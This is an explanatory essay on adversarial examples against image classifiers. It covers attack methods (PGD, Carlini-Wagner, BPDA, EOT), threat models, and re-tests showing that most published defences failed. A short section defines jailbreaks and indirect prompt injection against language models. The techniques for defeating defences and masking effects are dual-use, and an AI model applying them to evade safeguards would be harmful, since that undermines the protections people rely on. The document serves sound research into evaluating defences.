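# The track record of defences against adversarial examples, and how new defences should be evaluated

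## Adversarial examples, defences and what it means to test one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard example uses an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "car" or "ostrich". The classifier labels the original photograph correctly, but returns a different label after a change that a person can hardly see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied, they produced such a change for every image they tried.

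Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, and added random noise until the digits were hardly readable. A classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

A defence is any change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to prevent this. Researchers have published many defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing them, notes that other researchers soon show most to be ineffective. How much that record should count against the next defence depends on what a test can establish.

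### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Take an image x with true label y, a classifier f, a measure of distance D and a small number ε. An adversarial example is an image x′ for which

D(x, x′) ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes, as Carlini and colleagues state explicitly, that a change within the budget does not alter the true label. If ε were large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier that changed its answer might be correct. Many papers also require that the classifier labelled x correctly, while some count any x′ whose label differs from the label of x as adversarial.

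An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, by convention, people who propose attacks therefore report targeted ones, and people who propose defences try to withstand untargeted ones.

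As for distance, a colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3 colour channels), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two distances dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker alter all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps in ordinary eight-bit colour.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. It limits the overall size of the change and lets the attacker concentrate it in a few places.

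Which of two changes is smaller can depend on whether they are measured by ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Switching one number from 0 to 1 has size 1 under both distances, but moving every number by 8/255 has size 0.031 under ℓ∞ and about 1.74 under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither distance matches human eyesight exactly, and they make no claim about which is best. A budget therefore means little unless the distance is specified.

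### Why small changes add up

A toy classifier shows how an invisible change can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. To push a cat's score down, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one.

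Each of these changes moves the score by about 0.0003, which is next to nothing. But all 3,072 push the same way. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

8/255 × (3,072 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

A cat image with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.46, and the classifier labels it "dog". (This ignores numbers already close to 0 or 1, which have less room to move.) If a coin toss instead decides whether each number goes up or down by 8/255, the individual effects mostly cancel. The score then typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less, so random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker.

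The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the possible shift grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same. They also tested it on a linear model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25, which is large but still lets people read the digits, the error rate rose to 99%.

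It is less clear whether deep networks fail for the same reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly near an image and found it false. The original and its adversarial counterpart lay in different linear regions, and the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. But Carlini and Wagner found that the network's score for the wrong class changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line with many small kinks may still be nearly straight. The toy example shows that high-dimensional inputs are enough to make small changes powerful, but it does not settle why any given network is vulnerable.

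### How an attack searches

With the toy classifier, the attacker can read the best change directly from the weights. A neural network has no single set of weights that gives this change, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is a number used in training that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, in a single step, and called this the fast gradient sign method.

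One step is optimal for a linear model. In a network the gradient changes as soon as the image does, and a direction that was good at the start may be useless a little further on. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original image x.
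2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a number has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. Keep it between 0 and 1 as well.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with L for the loss and Proj for the correction in step 4, each round computes

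xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

For an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the correction shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it has grown longer. (The word "descent" is a leftover from training, where the aim is to lower the loss. Here the attacker climbs.)

To test how good PGD's stopping points are, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The results are encouraging, but they come from experiments on particular networks, and Mądry and colleagues accepted that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD does not find.

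PGD fixes the budget and pushes the loss as high as it can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. They fixed the outcome, a chosen wrong label t, and searched for the smallest change δ that produces it:

minimise  ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ),  where x + δ must still be a valid image.

The first term is the size of the change, and the second is a penalty that applies until the attack succeeds. In its simplest form, g is the amount by which the network's raw score for the leading other class exceeds its score for t, and it is zero once t's score is at least as high. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the total is lowest when nothing is changed, so the attack fails; if c is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. The attacker therefore repeats the search with different values of c to find the smallest that works.

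Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the penalty g on ordinary networks with no defence. The quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best version and the worst, and the worst was the loss that earlier work had most often suggested. An attack has to be engineered well, because a mediocre one makes any model look more robust than it is.

### What defences do, and what they claim

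Most defences belong to one of three families. The first is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples as the model trains and teaches it to label them correctly. The second tries to detect adversarial inputs so that the system can refuse them. A detector might measure how far an input lies from its neighbours, on the theory that adversarial examples are unusually far from other inputs. The third cleans the input before it reaches the classifier. Some methods compress the image or reduce its colour depth to try to remove the attacker's fine adjustments. PixelDefend, a more elaborate method, uses a generative model (a network that has learned what typical images look like) to replace the input with a more probable image close by.

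An attacker facing a detector must fool both the classifier and the detector with one image, while an attacker facing a cleaner needs a change that still works after the cleaning. Success is still possible in both cases, and an attack that ignores the added component doesn't properly test the defence.

A claim that a defence works has to specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, what they may change and what they know. The goal might be any wrong label or one specific label. Changes are usually limited to a maximum distance from the original input, under a stated distance measure, but other fields need other limits. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change the file in any way that keeps the program running as intended. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defence, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

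Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody could prove the defence's claim wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a complete claim in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Critics must also keep to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 does not refute that claim, since on a 32×32 colour image such a change can have an ℓ2 size of about 5.5. The attack may still show that the defence is of little practical use.

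Few real attackers limit themselves to tiny pixel changes, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this threat model is highly limited. They argue that the test is still worth passing because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. However, passing it is little evidence that a model can withstand attackers with more freedom.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

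One successful attack within the threat model is enough to refute a defence's claim. To prove the claim, the defender has to show that no such attack can succeed. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many there are, because each shows only that one attack failed with particular settings on particular images.

The usual measure of success has the same limitation. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the budget. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, one attack fools the model on 400 of them, another on 350, and together they cover 520 different images. The measured robust accuracy is then 48%. A third attack could lower that figure by fooling the model on some of the remaining 480 images, but it could not raise it, because the other 520 already count as failures. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound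 on the true worst-case accuracy.

Random sampling won't close the gap either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of showing that failure in a million trials, yet an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. A lower bound could close the gap, but establishing one requires a proof. Certified defences come with such a proof, which guarantees that no change within a given size alters the prediction. Testing any other defence gives only an upper bound, and how informative that bound is depends on the strength of the attack used.

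Defensive distillation, an early and much-noticed defence, shows how little testing against existing attacks can reveal about robustness. The method trains a second network to reproduce the softened outputs of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then tried their own attacks on networks defended this way and succeeded on 100% of the images. The 0.5% accurately measured how often the earlier attacks succeeded, but readers had taken it as a measure of the network's robustness.

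An attack can also fail against a defence that isn't robust. Some defences obfuscate the gradients that PGD follows, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

### Why the attacker knows the defence

Testers normally assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule in the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a key.

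Carlini and colleagues still allow a defence to keep something secret, provided the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Hiding the model helps less than one might expect. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original model.

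Slowing an attack down does not count as protection either. Athalye and colleagues argue that if adversarial examples take one second to find for one defence and ten seconds for another, the second defence is no more robust.

Because the attacker is assumed to know the defence, the most important test is an adaptive attack. Somebody designs this attack against a particular defence after its inventors have specified it completely, using all the information about it that the threat model allows. A static evaluation runs a fixed set of existing attacks made without knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider static evaluations of very limited use because people tuned those attacks on existing models, and they may well work badly on something new. If the inventors change the defence in response to an attack, the earlier result no longer covers it, and somebody has to design an attack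 on the new version.

### The counterparts for language models

For language models, a jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make it act against its user's intent. Terms vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls this indirect prompt injection and distinguishes it from the direct kind. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on a defence's true robustness, while a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because a better attacker may succeed more often.

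## What happened when published image defences were re-tested

Between 2017 and 2022, four studies re-tested 41 defences, nine to thirteen in each. Only two performed as well as their inventors had claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training. Of the other 39, some kept part of their claimed gain and some added nothing. A few of the useless ones had been added to models that were already robust, so the accuracy still looked respectable.

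### Ten detectors, 2017

Early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had gone badly, and by 2017 many researchers were trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten schemes from the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Three schemes trained a second network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. The other four relied on other statistical tests, or on blurring and randomisation.

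They tested each detector against up to three attackers. The first doesn't know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has to develop the attack on a substitute.

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their inventors had believed against the first attacker, who should be easy to stop. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Attacks developed on a substitute also worked, so keeping a detector's parameters secret did not protect it.

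A scheme by Grosse and others shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They added an extra label, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits and trained it to give that label to adversarial examples. The retrained classifier caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner made by attacking the original classifier, but when they attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time. The direct attack needed changes about 10% larger, with an average ℓ2 size of 2.26 instead of 2.05. A similar scheme by Gong and others, which used a separate detector network, caught 98% of the examples made against the original classifier and none of those made to fool the detector as well.

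Carlini and Wagner tested both schemes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, although neither team had claimed that its scheme worked there. To catch 70% of the adversarial pictures, the detectors had to wrongly flag 40% of the ordinary ones, and the informed attacker needed less than 5% more distortion than before. Testing on the digits in MNIST had made several of the ten schemes look better than they were, and Carlini and Wagner warned against relying on that dataset alone.

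### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues drew their sample from the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They took all nine defences that came without a proof and whose inventors argued that they had white-box robustness. This excluded two certified defences and one whose inventors claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine was a borderline case. Ma and others had proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input lies among its neighbours, as a way to study adversarial examples, and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

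The re-test followed each paper's own threat model. The attacker knew the network and the defence but not the random numbers that a randomised defence would draw. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these fully and one partly.

| Defence | Data and budget | What the inventors reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
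| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Their own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | Their attack fooled the weakest version 30% of the time | 55% |
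| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Claim not refuted | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

(ImageNet is a large collection of photographs and a much harder task than CIFAR-10. The two ℓ2 budgets are scaled by the number of pixels, which is why they look so small.)

For random resizing and padding, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the same image wrong ten times out of ten. On ImageNet they also ran targeted attacks, with the wrong label chosen at random, and succeeded on every image for both defences.

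The figures in the table are for each defence alone. The papers that introduced thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend also suggested combining these methods with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% in the re-test. Adversarial training alone reaches about 50% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model worse. PixelDefend did not improve an adversarially trained classifier either.

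Athalye and colleagues reported 55% accuracy for Defense-GAN, but added in a footnote that the principle behind the defence has 0% accuracy. The defence uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images resembling its training data. Given an input, the defence searches for the closest image the generator can produce and classifies that image instead. This would work if the generator could produce no adversarial examples. But Athalye and colleagues found images among the generator's outputs that were close to the original digit and that the classifier got wrong. The changes were less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Given one of these images, a search that always found the closest generated image would return it unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong.

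The actual search is inexact and moves the image slightly, which happens to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore wrote a second attack against the defence as built. It succeeded 45% of the time, which leaves the 55% in the table. Much of that 55% seems to come from errors in the search, so Defense-GAN might well be less robust if the search were more accurate. The 55% also can't be compared directly with the 47% for adversarial training, because Defense-GAN was tested on handwritten digits and adversarial training on colour pictures.

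The claim for cascade adversarial training, in the bottom row, survived because it was modest. It was based on the original paper's own test with a strong attack. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget of 0.015.

### Better testing and the same result, 2020

Two years later, researchers were testing their own defences much more seriously. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The samples differ (detectors in 2017, defences from one conference in 2018, and a selection from several conferences in 2020), but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large change. Code was also easier to obtain by 2020, when every team in the sample either published it or supplied it on request. When Athalye and colleagues wrote, four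 of the nine ICLR defences had complete public code.

For their own re-test, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from recent editions of ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a different idea, and where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported results for every defence they initially selected. Twelve protect image classifiers, and one detects adversarial recordings in speech recognition. The inventors claimed white-box robustness for all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence against the kind of input change its inventors said it could withstand.

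All thirteen fell. Several lost practically everything on CIFAR-10:

- A group of networks whose combined outputs act as an error-correcting code went from a reported 57% to under 5%.
- Another group, trained to disagree with one another, went from 48.4% to 0%.
- k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, went from 50.0% to 0.16% in its adversarially trained version.
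- EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision, kept 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Its inventors had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a budget three times as large.

Two detectors did no better. *The Odds are Odd* claimed that its detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but in the re-test it caught none, even though the classifier was wrong every time. The detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* also caught none, and the classifier's accuracy dropped to zero.

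The natural measure for two defences was how much the attacker had to change the input. One compressed images to protect against attackers who alter a few pixels by any amount. Its inventors reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. The new attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defence. The other, the speech detector, raised the median change an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 steps.

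A few defences kept some accuracy in the re-tests, but did only slightly better than a simpler model, or did worse. Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, had about 57% accuracy under its inventors' adaptive attack and 43.9% in the re-test. The same network without the blending had 42.5%. ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image, fell from 50% to 32% when combined with adversarial training, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone reaches over 40%. Without adversarial training, ME-Net fell from 35% to 15%, so it probably provides some robustness, but far less than first measured.

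Tramèr and colleagues were most surprised by a defence built from adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. They at first expected it to hold, since its design was simple and its inventors had written a sensible adaptive attack. When they re-tested it, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37% for one version and from 30% to 11% for the other. Some robustness remained, but even 37% was below the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

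In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay on the same study, Carlini (2020) counts only three of the thirteen papers as lacking an adaptive attack. The other ten included one, but it was too weak to reveal that the defence could be broken. Carlini had expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved, but they failed in the same way as earlier ones. The results are fairly secure, because twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

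### Defences that adjust to each input, 2022

Most of the defences discussed so far are fixed once training ends. A newer group runs an optimisation for every input, either to clean the image (purification) or to adjust the network to it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, choosing them to represent the variety of recent proposals. Six had appeared at major conferences, one at a workshop, and two only as preprints.

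The attacker had full access to the network and any added models, but not to the state of the random number generator. Croce and colleagues also attacked the underlying model without the defence, to show what each defence contributed. The table lists each defence by the first author of the paper that proposed it. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen.

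| Defence | Reported | Re-test | Underlying model alone | Running time, relative to that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Chen | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
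| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

In the first five rows, the underlying model was already robust, and the reported accuracies were too high by 5 to 13 percentage points. Those errors accounted for all of the defences' apparent benefit. On re-testing, four of the five defences made the model slightly worse and the fifth changed nothing. In the last four rows, the underlying model had little or no robustness, and the reported accuracies were too high by 29 to 52 points.

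Croce and colleagues describe the remaining improvements as minor. That is fair for Qian, Chen and Shi, but not really for Yoon, whose defence raised a model's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%. Yoon's defence is better described as partly broken. It lost half of its reported accuracy and takes 176 times as long to run, and adversarial training does better without the delay.

Yoon's defence cleans each image with a generative model that works in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and others proposed a closely related defence that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise little by little. The defence adds noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove it. Croce and colleagues put this method in the same class as Yoon's but did not include it among the nine, so the 33.7% figure is not an estimate of its robustness. Both methods use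 random numbers and a long chain of computation in which gradients can vanish or explode, and these two features complicate testing. High reported accuracy for a diffusion-based defence is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack dealt with both.

### How many defences have fallen

Published counts of broken defences differ. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of how well language models can break defences on their own, report over 30 peer-reviewed and published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put the number at over 50, all from top machine-learning venues. The counts rest on different lists, and both are lower bounds, so they do not contradict each other.

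The smaller total can be reconstructed from the works Carlini and colleagues cite: the studies of 2017, 2020 and 2022, plus two further works by Carlini from 2020 and 2023. The three studies cover 10 + 13 + 9 = 32 schemes, but only 29 papers, because the ten detectors came from seven papers. Carlini and colleagues leave the ICLR 2018 study off that list, though elsewhere in the same paper they say it broke eight defences. Athalye and colleagues themselves count seven. The 2022 batch also includes two preprints, so "peer-reviewed" is slightly inaccurate.

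The larger total, more than 50, is harder to check because Schwinn and colleagues don't list the defences they are counting. They cite the studies of 2018 and 2020, which account for 20 defences between them, and a 2018 paper by Uesato and others. Adding up defensive distillation and the four batches gives 1 + 10 + 7 + 13 + 9 = 40, with no defence counted twice. To get past 50, one would have to include the many smaller re-tests of one or two defences at a time. Tramèr and colleagues mention two such cases, and a more recent one concerned "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024. More than 50 is plausible, but readers can verify only about 40 defence by defence from the batch studies and the distillation result.

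Far more defences exist than anybody has re-tested. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. They narrowed these to 211 that definitely did, differed enough from one another and had public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could get the code from only 46 papers to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They then had language models attack the 51 implementations from those papers. They note that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences, so a successful attack does not prove that the original defence fails.

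## How the original evaluations went wrong

Most of the people who invented these defences had attacked them without success. The re-tests found adversarial examples that those attacks had missed. Many of the attacks had followed gradients that gave no useful direction. Others had maximised a quantity that had little to do with whether the attack succeeded, stopped after too few steps or contained a bug.

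### How a defence can hide the gradient

PGD can only increase the loss if the gradient shows which direction increases it. A program computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the system step by step to compute the loss. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse and multiplies their derivatives, which measure how strongly each step's output responds to a small change in its input. If one step's derivative is zero, the whole product is zero, however sensitive the other steps are.

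Researchers already used the term gradient masking for any defence that leaves attackers without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design necessarily has this effect. The narrower term excludes networks that learn misleading gradients during training without being designed to. They distinguished shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong; stochastic gradients, which change randomly from one computation to the next; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which are too small or too large to use.

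### Shattered gradients: rounding, worked by hand

One simple defence rounds pixel values, in the hope of wiping out the attacker's fine adjustments. Take an image with only three pixels and a classifier that computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.2

and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The defence g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. The image is (0.52, 0.38, 0.84), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) and scores 0.2, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.08.

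PGD uses the gradient, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. If x₁ rises from 0.52 to 0.521, the score doesn't change, because both values round to 0.5. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the points where the result jumps, such as 0.45 and 0.55, where it doesn't exist. The gradient of the defended classifier is therefore (0, 0, 0), so PGD never moves from its starting point, and a tester who trusts it records the image as robust.

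The remedy is to pretend, on the backward pass only, that rounding does nothing. A rounded pixel is close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1. In symbols, for an image x̂ and a classifier f,

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

In the example this gives the gradient (2, −1, 1). To lower the score, the attacker decreases x₁ and x₃ and increases x₂. With steps of 0.02 the attack goes like this:

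| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0.38, 0.84) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.82) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.42, 0.80) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.44, 0.78) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.46, 0.76) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) | −0.1 |

The first three steps have no visible effect. At the fourth, two pixels cross a rounding boundary and the answer becomes "dog". Each of these pixels has moved by only 0.08, but its rounded value changes by 0.1. The third pixel never crosses a boundary, so its change has no effect. The score falls by 0.3 in total, compared with 0.32 without the defence.

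Athalye and colleagues generalised this into backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When an operation in a network has no useful derivative, the attacker finds a smooth function that gives roughly the same output, runs the forward pass through the real operation, and uses the smooth function's derivative on the backward pass. Using the substitute on both passes amounts to attacking a different network. When Athalye and colleagues tried that, the attack was useless against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step goes in a slightly wrong direction.

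Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wrote a special attack for these codes, but BPDA, which replaced the encoding's sudden jumps with gradual ramps, was far stronger. It reduced accuracy to 1% with about half the perturbation budget the inventors had used.

Computer arithmetic can shatter a gradient too, even when every step is differentiable on paper. The defence based on error-correcting codes used a sigmoid function to map each network's raw output to between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm, and the usual loss took a second logarithm. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, and its computed derivative is exactly 0. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm and used Carlini and Wagner's loss, which works on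 raw scores, and accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, restarted every attack five times and kept any image that succeeded along the way, which reduced accuracy to under 5%.

### Random gradients and averaging

A randomised defence draws new random numbers each time it classifies an image, so the gradient is different each time. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 40 draws has the right sign about 90% of the time.

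Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this averaging at every step of the attack. If t is the random transformation that the defence applies, the attacker follows

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where E stands for the average over all possible draws and t₁ to tₖ are k actual draws. The first equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

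"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed a defence that rescales a picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at random in a frame of 331, which allows about 12,500 combinations. The paper tested the defence by attacking a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed anything larger as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. Expectation over transformation (EOT) takes a fresh sample of combinations at each step, so it doesn't need to go through them all.

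What the attacker averages also matters. For Mixup Inference, the defence that blends each input with other images, the inventors ran a weak attack several times and averaged the finished adversarial images, which is unlikely to work if the individual attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead accounted for the blending at every step of the attack. ME-Net's inventors restarted their attack from many points, but each step followed the gradient of only one random draw. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws per step was enough to produce the much lower accuracies in the re-test.

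Athalye and colleagues made a mistake when they re-tested one randomised defence. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) proposed switching off units at random in a trained network, keeping those with large outputs more often and scaling up the outputs that remained. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws and reported an accuracy of 0% under attack. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that this result came from a weakened copy of the defence. The original averages the network's outputs over many draws before choosing a label. Carlini left out this averaging when he wrote the copy, and then needed twice the prescribed number of samples per layer to keep accuracy on ordinary images at about 83%.

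The 2018 attack stopped working once the averaging was restored, and the defence was as accurate under it as its inventors had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, fewer than half of the targeted attacks succeeded. But adversarial images made against the network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning on the forward pass and left it out on the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA. This cut the accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion that the defence was broken was therefore correct, even though it was based on a faulty test. The mistake was discovered only because both teams had released their code.

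### Long computations and a change of variable

Some defences clean an image in a loop, and each round of the loop multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 200 rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 grows it about 190-million-fold. Defense-GAN uses such a loop to search for the closest generated image. In its original evaluation, the attack ran through the whole search with no limit on the size of the change to the image, and still fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.

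Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by a change of variable, also called reparameterisation. Let g be the cleaning loop and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Writing the image as x = h(z) then gives

f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).

The loop has dropped out, and the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients. For Defense-GAN, the generator G can serve as h. The attack minimises

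‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where x is now the original image. The first term keeps the generated image close to x, and the second is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. Each image took 50,000 steps and less than a minute, and the search succeeded every time.

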